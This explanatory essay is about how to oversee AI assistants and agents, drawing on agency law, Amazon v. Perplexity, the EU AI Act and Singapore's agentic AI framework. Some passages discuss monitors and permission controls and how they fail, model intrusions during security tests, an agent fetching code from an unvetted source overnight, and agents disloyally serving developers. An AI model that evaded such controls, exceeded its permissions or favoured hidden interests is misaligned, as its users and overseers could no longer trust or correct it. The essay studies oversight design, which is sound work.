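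Whether the assistant is part of the buyer depends more on what an update changes than on the developer's power to alter the assistant overnight. A patient needn't conclude that her pacemaker has stopped being part of her body because the manufacturer can update its software. The buyer's dictated notes survive an update to the assistant, but the model that interprets them may not, and the same update reaches thousands of other companies. Her notes are therefore a much better candidate for being part of her than the model is.

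Even if the buyer and her assistant together form a single thinker, an overseer can't ask that thinker why the hinges are late or hold it responsible. The people who instructed, configured and updated the assistant have to explain what they did.

### What a principal can't see or specify

The principal-agent problem is economists' term for the difficulty of getting someone else to act in your interests. Kolt illustrates it with a challenge that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, proposed for AI agents: turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The person who gives an agent this instruction faces four difficulties.

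*Hidden information.* Before she deploys the agent, she may not know whether it can do the job. Afterwards, she can easily measure the profit, but she can't easily tell whether the agent misled customers to make it. American law requires human agents to tell their principals the facts the principals would want to know. That duty is harder to apply to an AI system because researchers are still working out how to establish what information such a system has.

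*Authority.* The instruction doesn't specify which website to use, what to sell or which customers to approach. A human agent must interpret vague instructions reasonably and sometimes ask for clarification. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about what their principals want, so they ask more often. That would help with expensive decisions, but an agent that asks about everything returns the work to its principal and adds to approval fatigue.

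A human agent owes the principal a duty of loyalty. He may not secretly profit from the principal's deal, help the other side or use confidential information for himself. An AI agent may have no interests of its own and still fail to serve its user. It might pass her data to a developer that wants to train new models, or favour products from sellers that pay the developer. One remedy Kolt considers is to presume that an agent is disloyal until it can show how its actions benefit the user.

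*Further delegation.* A human agent can normally appoint a subagent only with the principal's consent, or in an unforeseen emergency when he can't reach the principal. Some AI agents can create others to help with a task. It is then unclear whether a new agent should report problems to the agent that created it or to the person who set the task, who probably knows much less about what the new agent is doing.

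Solving all four wouldn't protect everyone. A perfectly loyal assistant might lie to suppliers to get the buyer a better price. Kolt therefore argues that AI agents should also serve a wider set of social interests. That seems right, though it adds the public to an already long list of parties whose wishes can conflict.

### Where the usual remedies fall short

Employers deal with these problems by rewarding good work, watching what people do and punishing misconduct. Kolt argues that each remedy may work less well on AI agents.

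A bonus appeals to an employee's self-interest, which an AI agent may not have. Developers could perhaps give an agent self-interest, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver points out that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. Kolt adds that bonuses address motivation, while AI agents often fail because they lack competence. Neither motivation nor lack of competence explains the intrusions during Anthropic's security tests well, since the models were competent and had no detectable aims of their own.

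Monitoring is difficult because agents act quickly and at large scale, and because people often use them for things they can't do or judge themselves. Other AI systems can help monitor agents, but they can fail in similar ways. Kolt's argument is weaker for monitoring than for incentives, because an employer can log and rerun an AI assistant's decisions more easily than a junior buyer's.

Punishment has the most obvious problem, since a fine matters a great deal to the companies that build and deploy software but not to the software itself. Kolt concludes that governments need rules for dividing liability among the people who design, operate and use agents, and better ways to see what the agents are doing.

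Kolt uses agency law to analyse the problem but doesn't claim that courts should apply it directly. Most lawyers think a program can't be an agent in the legal sense. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American law, describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", though it adds the words "at present". Some scholars would apply agency law more readily as systems become more autonomous.

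The legal scholar Simon Chesterman thinks that treating an AI system as a legal agent would help least in the cases where people most need help. A principal isn't liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority. If the assistant were legally an agent and ordered 10,000 hinges instead of 1,000, the company might argue that it had never authorised such an order. That argument is weaker if the assistant is only the company's tool, so calling a system a tool can keep people responsible for it.

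### Amazon v. Perplexity

American judges had to decide whose tool an AI agent was in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes how the system worked when someone used it to shop on Amazon:

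1. The user told the Assistant what to find.
2. The browser, running on the user's own computer, fetched a page from Amazon's servers and displayed it.
3. The Assistant took screenshots and sent them to Perplexity's servers.
4. Perplexity's servers sent back instructions for navigating the site.
5. The Assistant carried out those instructions in the user's browser.

Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in the store. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the dispute centered on Perplexity's decision not to send a "user-agent string" that would have told Amazon an AI agent was active and let Amazon block it. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) add in *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* that Amazon alleged that Comet disguised its requests as ordinary browsing and sent private account information to Perplexity's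 servers.

After technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter failed, Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the Assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she thought Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission even if Amazon's customers had given theirs. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect.

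On appeal, Perplexity argued that its computers had never entered Amazon's, and that any intention to enter the protected parts of the site was the user's. It compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in someone's address at checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers were not passive, because they directed the Assistant's steps. It also pointed out that Perplexity itself had likened the Assistant to an efficient human shopper (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

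The judges seemed unsure at the June hearing. According to a Reuters report on Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, and said Congress had not designed a 1986 law with AI in mind.

On 4 August 2026 the three judges ruled for Perplexity and lifted the injunction. They found that Perplexity's servers didn't communicate directly with Amazon's, and that the user, rather than Perplexity, had used the Assistant to get in. The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without permission, and the judges read this to mean a person. They wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The Californian claim failed for the same reason.

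They also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. SCC Online reports that they found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, partly because a shopper who had a worse experience through the Assistant would blame the Assistant.

The ruling is narrow. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that they also declined to decide whether a developer with more control over its agent might itself be "accessing" a website. Because the appeal concerned only a temporary order, they decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far.

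Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for powerful and potentially destructive AI agents, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026). The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported, and the case continues in the lower court.

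### What the ruling turned on

The judges did not base their decision on the extended mind, the idea that would make the Assistant part of the shopper. The ruling would have been the same whether a customer had trusted the Assistant with every purchase for a year or had opened it for the first time that morning. The judges also did not ask whether comparing prices would count as thinking if the shopper did it in her head.

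| Question about the Assistant | What could change the answer |
|---|---|
| Does Perplexity access Amazon's computers? | Direct contact between the two companies' servers, or more control by Perplexity |
| Is the Assistant closely coupled to the shopper? | How often she consults it and whether she checks what it tells her |
| Would its work count as her thinking? | Whether it recalls her preferences or makes trade-offs she has never considered |
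| Is it an agent? | Whether it finds another way to the goal when the usual way fails |

The sentence about tools and persons explains only why the Assistant couldn't be the one accessing Amazon's computers. Perplexity could have been, because the legal definition of "whoever" includes companies. Perplexity did well because of how it had built the product. Ropes & Gray (2026) therefore advise developers that designs that keep the user's device as the point of contact carry less risk under this law.

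This matters for the furniture buyer, whose assistant runs on its developer's servers and connects to her mailbox from there. If it also logged in to a supplier's website from there, the developer's servers would be contacting the supplier's directly. A court might then reach a different result than it would for a Comet user, even if both buyers gave the same instructions and got the same hinges.

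The distinction also separates parts that an overseer would normally examine together. The Assistant on the user's computer took the screenshots and clicked, while Perplexity's servers worked out where to click. The judges said the Assistant couldn't operate wholly independently because it relied on the user and those servers. But the two parts together could still pass the tests for agency, even though neither is a legal person.

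### Where this leaves users

EFF, a digital rights group, welcomed the decision. The judges relied on the technical description in its brief, and it has long objected to large companies using the hacking law against developers of useful tools. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which also supported Perplexity's appeal, called the decision a win for user control and for journalists and researchers who study online platforms.

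The ruling may be less favorable to users than this suggests. The judges worried that a ruling against Perplexity could make users criminally liable for helping it access Amazon's computers. But if the user is the one who accesses them, Amazon might pursue her instead. The judges noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, thinks the appeals court replaced a bad precedent with a better one. In comments on the same post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks where the decision leaves Perplexity's users.

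A hacking claim against an ordinary shopper looks fairly weak. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that someone who may use part of a computer system doesn't break the federal anti-hacking law by using it for an improper purpose. Shoppers may use their own accounts, so the same reasoning seems to cover them. A contract claim looks more plausible if Amazon's terms forbid AI agents. Goldman warns that if courts enforce every such term, people could get into legal trouble just because they didn't read the rules of each site they visit. He also sees a problem with not enforcing them, since a company that has clearly said it doesn't want these agents would have little way to keep them out.

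He also expects courts to look more closely at how much developers help their users. At some point, a developer would become the one legally acting, but nobody yet knows where that point is.

### Whether users have a right to delegate

Amazon's customers may search, compare and buy in their own accounts. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should decide whether a customer may have software do these things for her. They propose a delegation right that would let her authorise an agent to use privileges she already has. The agent would act under her identity and could do only what she could do by hand in the account, and she could withdraw the authorisation at any time.

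If the platform decides, it can protect its payment systems and other people's data, but it can also block an agent because the agent competes with its own products. Atkins (2026) reports in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* that Perplexity accused Amazon of this. The power to block can also discourage developers from building useful agents. Suppose, with invented figures, that adapting an agent to a shopping site costs $60,000 and creates $100,000 of value. Once the developer has spent the money, the platform can demand half of the value and threaten to block the agent if the developer refuses. The developer would receive $50,000 and lose $10,000 overall, so a developer who expects this threat won't build the agent.

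If the user decides, that threat disappears, but some of the harm from a careless agent would fall on people other than her and the developer. The agent might overload the site or copy messages that other people sent her in confidence.

Zhang and Xu prefer certified delegation, under which a platform could refuse an agent that failed standards for security, auditing and the user's authorisation, but couldn't refuse one that met them just because it was automated. In their model this does better than giving either side complete control. The simulations use assumed values and don't estimate what would happen at Amazon, and the result depends on certifiers being able to tell safe agents from unsafe ones. Still, the proposal shows that accepting that an agent acts entirely for its user is compatible with wanting someone else to inspect it.

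### Blaming the software

A company that deploys an AI system may claim that the system acted by itself. Air Canada made a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) and lost before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on the airline's website told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. Another page on the site explained that the airline's policy didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, rejected the idea, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages plus interest and fees.

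Air Canada's chatbot answered questions and didn't pursue a goal over several steps, so the case offers little guidance on agents. It is also only a small-claims decision. But the reasoning doesn't depend on how simple the chatbot was, because Air Canada was responsible for the information on its website, whatever produced it.

A California statute, AB 316, has restricted a similar defence since January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault. If the assistant ordered 10,000 hinges, the company and the developer could therefore blame each other, but neither could defend itself by arguing that the assistant acted autonomously.

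### Overseeing a tool without making it a person

The law can treat a system as its user's tool even when the user is badly placed to supervise it. Suppose 10,000 people each place ten orders through a shopping agent, and an update makes it randomly choose the wrong seller in one order out of 200. About 500 of the 100,000 orders go wrong, but about 95% of the users never see a bad order, and nearly all the others see only one, which they may dismiss as bad luck. Each user might be legally responsible for the use of her account, but only someone who monitors the agent across all its users is likely to notice the pattern.

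Monitoring the agent in this way doesn't require giving it rights, property or legal duties. A passenger lift has a serial number, a weight limit, a maintenance log and an inspector without being treated as a person. The user-agent string that Amazon wanted would have provided part of this monitoring. Amazon could have seen that an AI agent was active, but the string wouldn't have settled whether the shopper, Perplexity or both should answer for what the agent did.

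## Choosing the oversight and revising it, with four worked cases

The first five steps establish what a system can do, how closely its user relies on it, whether it pursues goals by itself and who is accountable for it. The next step is to choose the oversight measures. Most deployments need some measures that work through the user and some aimed at the system, and the same assistant may need different measures for different jobs.

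### What each kind of oversight consists of

| Aimed at | Measure | Example for the furniture buyer's assistant | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Clear review | She sees the supplier, price and date before an order goes out | She approves without reading |
| User | Correction | She can edit a draft, reverse a booking or fix a wrong note | She doesn't notice the error |
| User | Protection from tampering | Every stored note shows who added it, and she can restore old versions | An outsider's text gets in under her name |
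| System | Its own identity and credentials | It signs in as the buyer's assistant, not as the buyer | Staff lend it their passwords to save time |
| System | Narrow permissions | It can order from three suppliers, up to $5,000, until Friday | The limit exists only as an instruction to the model |
| System | Logs | The IT department keeps a copy of every message it sends | Nobody reads them |
| System | Independent monitoring | A separate program flags an order ten times the usual size | The monitor makes the same mistakes as the assistant |
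| System | Incident reports | Staff tell the company and the developer when an order goes wrong | Everyone treats each case as a one-off |
| System | A way to stop it | The IT department can halt it and cancel its credentials | It stops halfway through a deal |

Review works best when it is rare and easy to understand. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises organisations to require approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. The request should be short and make the risk clear. For the riskiest actions, the approver may have to write down a reason. In one of the framework's case studies, Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, explains complicated commands in plain language. Before backing up a database, for example, it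 tells the user that it will ask for a password and won't change the original data.

IMDA also suggests tracking how often people reject or change what an agent proposes, and how long they take to respond. A buyer who rejects one proposal in 200 may be approving the rest out of habit, or the assistant may be wrong only that often. Her response times help to tell these apart, because if she approves a two-page contract in three seconds, she hasn't read it.

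For permissions, IMDA prefers limits that the software enforces over instructions that a model might ignore. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, describes a payroll agent that gets a new credential for each monthly run. The credential lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't allow, so the agent can't raise the cap even if a malicious email tells it to. The agent never sees salaries or account numbers, because the hardware does the calculations that use them and gives the agent only reference numbers. This is the company's own account of its product, but the buyer's employer could apply the same idea with an ordinary spending limit at the bank.

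IMDA says each agent should have a unique identity tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. The records should show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user, and that user shouldn't be able to give it more access than she has. Logs need to cover what the agent did as well as the reasons it gave, because a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions, as the security-test incidents of 2026 also suggest. If an agent needs approval and nobody is available to give it, IMDA recommends refusing by default.

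### What current frameworks ask for

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* systems, a class defined mainly by a system's purpose. It covers safety components of certain regulated products and uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment. Ordering hinges isn't on the list, so the buyer's company would have no obligations under these rules for her third-month assistant.

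For systems on the list, the European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current legal text. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The people assigned to oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system "in a safe state". When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

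Article 14 also requires providers, roughly the developers, to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of that bias. This seems right, because a warning about over-reliance won't help an overseer much if she has ninety seconds per decision and "accept" is the only large button on the screen.

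None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, after delays in preparing the technical standards that developers need to comply. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of the product they belong to.

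Those guidelines, which are not binding, would make it hard for vendors to avoid the high-risk class through wording. If a provider presents an assistant as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the assistant's purpose. A disclaimer in the terms of service wouldn't help if the advertising promoted those uses. According to the law firm Freshfields, adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the class, because systems in the class are already required to have human involvement, though a reviewer may help support an argument that the system only does preparatory work. Splitting a system into several agents doesn't help either, because under the guidelines they are assessed as a whole.

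Singapore's framework gives organisations guidance specifically on agents. The first version dates from January 2026, according to MDDI's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA published a revised version in May. Like *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the framework separates what an agent can do from how independently it does it. An organisation then considers how bad an error would be and how likely one is.

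Dayos, a company that automates business software, scored each type of request to its own IT department by how severe an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between programs, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Sorting by type of action is sensible, but Dayos's scoring seems to understate the risk of password resets. An impostor who obtained one could read a mailbox, which can't be undone, long before the next audit.

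American work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to apply existing identity standards to agents. Access systems would distinguish agents from humans, link each agent to the person who delegated authority to it, and record its actions under its own identity. Much of the paper consists of open questions, such as how to give an agent the fewest permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict its tasks. The project would start with agents inside organisations, leave personal and public-facing agents for later, and exclude systems that only retrieve documents and answer questions. In a November conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) reported over 600 formal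 responses and said the demonstration project was still at the planning stage.

All three efforts classify systems by what they do and what damage they could cause, not by whether a system is part of its user's mind. They therefore give the buyer's notes no special protection on that ground.

### The case for restraint

That kind of protection might matter a great deal if the extended mind thesis is true. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes be as serious as interfering with their person, and that some social activity might turn out to be less like communication and "more akin to thought". If the buyer is thinking when she dictates to her assistant, it is more intrusive for her employer to record the dictation than to read her email.

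*Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) examines what the thesis would mean for the right to mental integrity, which protects people from interference with their minds without their consent. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes such a right but doesn't define it. Most people would agree that rearranging Inga's memories by altering her brain infringes it. Tesink and colleagues argue that if Otto's notebook is part of the physical basis of his memory, someone who tears out the page with the museum's address just after he says he wants to go there could infringe his right in the same way.

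They don't argue that the thesis is true, and only things that meet its conditions would be protected. Their minimal version of the right covers intentionally altering someone's mental states by physically altering what realises them. If the buyer's stored notes are part of her mind, an employer who secretly edited them would clearly be doing this, but a developer who garbled them by accident might not be. The minimal version doesn't cover merely reading the notes, although one of the definitions that Tesink and colleagues survey also covers reading mental states without valid consent. The buyer could consent to monitoring, but her consent means less if she would lose her job by refusing.

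Arguments from cognitive liberty, people's freedom to direct their own thinking, don't depend on the extended mind thesis. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* discusses OpenAI's retirement of its GPT-4o model in 2026, which affected an estimated 800,000 users. Many users objected, and the paper argues that critics treated these objections as evidence of unhealthy dependence instead of listening to what the users said they had lost. It recommends that institutions presume users are competent to interpret their own experience unless there is good reason to think otherwise.

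The paper also distinguishes limiting a product's behaviour from intervening in how a person thinks or feels. A spending cap on the buyer's assistant is an example of the first, and a setting that interrupts her whenever she seems too attached to it is an example of the second. The distinction is useful, but it is less clear where the extended mind thesis applies, because wiping the assistant's memory would change the product and, if the notes are part of her mind, would change her too.

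The main reply to all these arguments is that other people have rights too. A fraudulent order wrongs the supplier who receives it, whether the fraud began in the buyer's brain, in her assistant or in both. The buyer's freedom of thought does not give her a right to send it. EU lawmakers reasoned similarly in July 2026, when they adopted a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. They accepted that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, but justified it as a proportionate way to protect others and limited it to realistic depictions of identifiable people. Mental integrity is a different right, so this is only an analogy, but the same reasoning would support logging what the assistant sends to suppliers.

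The reply is weaker when the user is the only person at risk. An employer can't cite the suppliers' interests to justify reading notes that never affect them. Even where third parties do justify a limit, *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* reasonably argues that the institution should still acknowledge that it is exercising authority over the user, state its grounds, account for the downsides and let her contest the decision.

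### A rule for uncertain cases

Often nobody will know whether oversight through the user is enough. The following rule for such cases is derived here from elementary decision theory and doesn't appear in any of the frameworks above. Let p be the probability that separate oversight is needed, meaning that it would prevent a serious harm the user would let pass. Let C be the cost of separate oversight when it isn't needed, and L the loss from not having it when it is. C and L must be in the same units, such as thousands of dollars.

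Overseeing separately has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and not doing so has an expected cost of pL. Separate oversight is the better choice when

(1 − p)C < pL, which is the same as p > C/(C + L)

Suppose C is 2. If the assistant can sign large contracts, L might be 50, and the threshold is 2/52, or about 4%. The company should then oversee the assistant separately even if it is fairly confident that the buyer's checking is enough. If the assistant can only order samples that the company can return, L might be 3, and the threshold rises to 2/5, or 40%.

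The dispute about extended minds affects the rule through C. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the assistant's notes are part of the buyer's mind, and that reading them would then cause a harm of 20. This expected harm of 6 raises C from 2 to 8. The threshold for reading the notes becomes about 14% when L is 50 and 73% when L is 3. So a company should account for the possibility that the thesis is true, but it doesn't have to decide whether it is.

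It makes sense to apply the rule to each measure separately. Keeping a log might cost 0.5, while having a manager approve every message might cost 10. If either would prevent a loss of 50, the thresholds are about 1% and 17%, so a company that estimates p at 5% should keep the log and skip the approvals. The threshold is higher for a measure that prevents only part of the loss. If monitoring would prevent only half of a loss of 50, L is effectively 25, and with C at 2 the threshold rises from about 4% to about 7%.

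The arithmetic can't make up for bad estimates. A vendor has reason to estimate p too low, and an employer may forget to include the intrusion on its staff in C. The rule is more reliable for comparing two systems than for producing an exact cut-off. It also shows that a company can often avoid intrusive monitoring by reducing L, for example with a $500 spending limit, which makes it hardly matter whether the buyer reads every message about an order.

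### Four systems, step by step

The systems and numbers in this table are invented. The estimates of p stand in for the evidence an overseer would collect in the earlier steps.

| Step | Memory aid | Shopping assistant | Coding agent | Standing personal agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe | Returns a retired teacher's dictated notes word for word and can't send anything | Finds products and fills a basket; the shopper approves each step | Rewrites part of a company's software overnight with no approvals | Keeps a consultant's notes, answers his email, starts tasks and other agents |
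| 2. Coupling | Very close on all four conditions | Loose; she uses it twice a month and checks it | Frequent use, but it produces code that the programmer has never endorsed | Very close for recall, loose for tasks it starts |
| 3. Parity | Her remembering | Comparing prices would count as thinking, and is partly hers; paying is an act | Finding bugs would count as thinking, but probably not hers | Recall is his remembering; negotiating probably isn't his thinking |
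| 4. Agency | No | Yes, within narrow limits | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Acts for | The teacher | The shopper, unless sellers pay the developer to favour them | The company, through the programmer | The consultant, though other agents take instructions from his agent |
| C, L and threshold | For reading her notes: 20, 3, 87% | 2, 3, 40% | 2, 50, 4% | For monitoring its actions: 5, 50, 9% |
| Estimated p | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
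| 6. Oversight | Through the user, with strong protection from tampering | Through the user, with test purchases by others | Separate, plus her review of the code | Separate for its actions; his notes stay private |
| Result | Extension, if the thesis is right | Agent | Agent | Extension and agent, if the thesis is right |

The teacher has early memory loss, so her case resembles Otto's. To test her aid for agency, someone could remove the note with her dentist's address and then ask the aid for the address. The aid reports that it has no such note. If it instead searched the web and offered an address, it would be starting to find its own way to a goal, and it would be giving her an address she had never endorsed.

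Overseeing the aid through its user isn't enough, because a person with memory loss may not notice that a note has changed or vanished. She needs protection that doesn't depend on her noticing, such as an automatic history of every change and an alert to a relative she has chosen when anyone other than the user edits an entry. The relative needn't be able to read the notes. The developer should still test each update, but it can use invented notes and check that they come back word for word. The user would need the same protection even if Adams and Aizawa were right that such an aid isn't part of her mind.

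The shopping assistant passes a simple agency test because it finds and proposes another shop when the kettle a shopper wants is out of stock. It counts as an agent even though the shopper approves every step and American judges called a similar assistant a tool in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. But she can refuse any proposal and can usually return the kettle. She rejects about one proposal in five, which suggests that she reads them.

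When the assistant asks for her approval, she sees what it chose but not what it left out, such as a cheaper shop that pays the developer no commission. She can't find such omissions by reading more carefully. A consumer organisation could find them without monitoring her shopping, by giving the assistant the same request from many test accounts and comparing the results with the prices available. Asking for her approval less often might also help. If buying a kettle takes twelve approvals, she will probably stop reading before she reaches the one that authorises the payment.

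At six in the evening, the programmer sets her coding agent to replace an old payments component throughout the company's web shop, and she comes back at nine the next morning. During the night, a website that supplies some of the code goes down, and the agent downloads a copy from somewhere else. Switching sources shows the kind of adaptability that counts as evidence of agency under the test, but it could also let malicious code into the shop.

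For comparison, CodeBuddy's default settings let it read files without approval. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval to run a command can be permanent for a project. CodeBuddy can ask again if a command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, for instance because someone has attached a second instruction to a routine download. At three in the morning nobody is there to answer, so under IMDA's advice the agent should not go ahead. The programmer might then find at nine that it stopped at ten past six. The company can reduce such delays by listing trusted download sites in advance.

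The agent should have its own account, work on a copy of the software and have no password for the live shop. The company should keep the agent's logs where the agent can't edit them and run a monitor that can stop the agent. The programmer still reviews the new code before the company uses it. Her review can catch a bug in the payments page, but it can't show whether the agent sent customer data to another website overnight.

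The consultant's agent counts as both an extension of him and an agent. For three years he has told it whom he met and what they agreed, and he rarely takes a call without asking it. He relies on it for recall about as much as Otto relies on his notebook. It also watches his inbox, decides by itself that an unpaid invoice needs chasing, and starts one agent to write to the client and another to rebook his train. Each function needs its own oversight, because being good at recall doesn't make it safe at writing to clients.

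IMDA's case study on OpenClaw, an agent of this general kind, recommends creating several agents with narrow roles rather than a single all-powerful one. It also recommends giving the agent dedicated credentials, keeping it off devices that hold sensitive data, attempting forbidden actions to check that the controls block them, and not leaving it unsupervised for long. Much of this advice conflicts with the consultant's reasons for wanting the agent, since he wants one that has access to everything and works while he is busy.

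Dividing the system in two would address some of these concerns. One part would store his notes and answer his questions, with the same protection as the teacher's aid. The other would do the work and get only the facts it needs for each job, such as the invoice number and the client's address. Each agent it starts would have its own identity linked to the consultant, an expiry date, and permissions no wider than his. Stopping the working part would stop all of these agents but leave his notes readable, so a problem such as a rude email to a client would not cut him off from his memory.

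The division won't be perfect, because emails to clients will draw on the consultant's notes and a log of the emails will reveal some of those notes. This is why C is 5 in this case and only 2 for the coding agent. The developer also shouldn't use the division to argue that each half is harmless. The EU's draft guidelines assess such systems as a whole, and the halves can fail together. If a fraudster emails a false account number and the system stores it as the client's, the consultant will misremember the number and his agent may send money to that account. Recording where each note came from protects against both errors.

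It is less clear who should oversee the agent, because he has no IT department. IMDA's framework is for organisations, and Booth and colleagues leave individual agents for later work. The developer could monitor the agent's actions, but it might then see his notes and would be checking its own product. His bank could give the agent a card with a $200 limit without learning anything about what he remembers. Limits set by the businesses an agent deals with are probably the least intrusive independent oversight available to someone like him.

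### When to classify again

A classification holds only while the facts behind it do. IMDA recommends that organisations define in advance which changes set off a review. These are the main ones, with the step to return to:

- The system gains a power to spend, send, delete or start other agents (step 1, then agency).
- Someone replaces step-by-step approval with automatic approval (step 1).
- The user starts approving faster or rejecting less, or a new person takes over the system (coupling).
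- The system begins to store personal notes, or to return content that its user never endorsed (coupling and parity).
- The developer updates the model (agency, using the earlier tests again).
- Another company takes over the servers, or sellers begin to pay the developer (whom the system acts for).
- The organisation uses the system for a new purpose (all the steps).
- Something goes wrong, or nearly does (whichever step the incident casts doubt on).

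A new purpose can also change an organisation's legal position. The European Commission explains that, under the AI Act, an organisation that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk may take on the duties of a provider. If the furniture company started using the buyer's assistant to rank applicants for jobs in its workshop, it could have to meet some of the obligations of a company that builds such software.

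Reviews can loosen oversight as well as tighten it. If a company never removes a measure, staff will end up clicking through approvals and nobody will read the logs. Dayos says it will reconsider whether its agent can handle some of the riskiest requests once better safeguards have been shown to work. If the consultant took away his agent's power to send email, much of the monitoring would no longer be needed.

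### What each mistake costs

If an organisation relies on the user to oversee a system that needed separate oversight, most of the harm may fall on other people. A supplier may deliver an order that nobody meant to place, or a customer's data may leave the company overnight. The user may be blamed for something she had no realistic chance of noticing. The same fault can continue for months across thousands of accounts.

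Needless separate oversight mostly harms the user. She may stop writing candid notes because her manager could read them, which would make the memory aid less useful. The logs become another store of private information that someone could steal. If the restrictions are annoying enough, she may move her work to a personal account, where the company has no oversight. She may also check less carefully herself because she assumes someone else is checking.

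People harmed by too little oversight are less likely to complain than people harmed by too much. A buyer who loses access to her notes knows at once what happened and whom to call, but a supplier who loses a contract because an assistant misread his prices may never find out that software made the decision. A company that adjusts its oversight only when people complain will therefore tend to make it too weak. One simple correction is for every message an assistant sends by itself to identify the sender as an AI system and give the address of a person who can look into mistakes.
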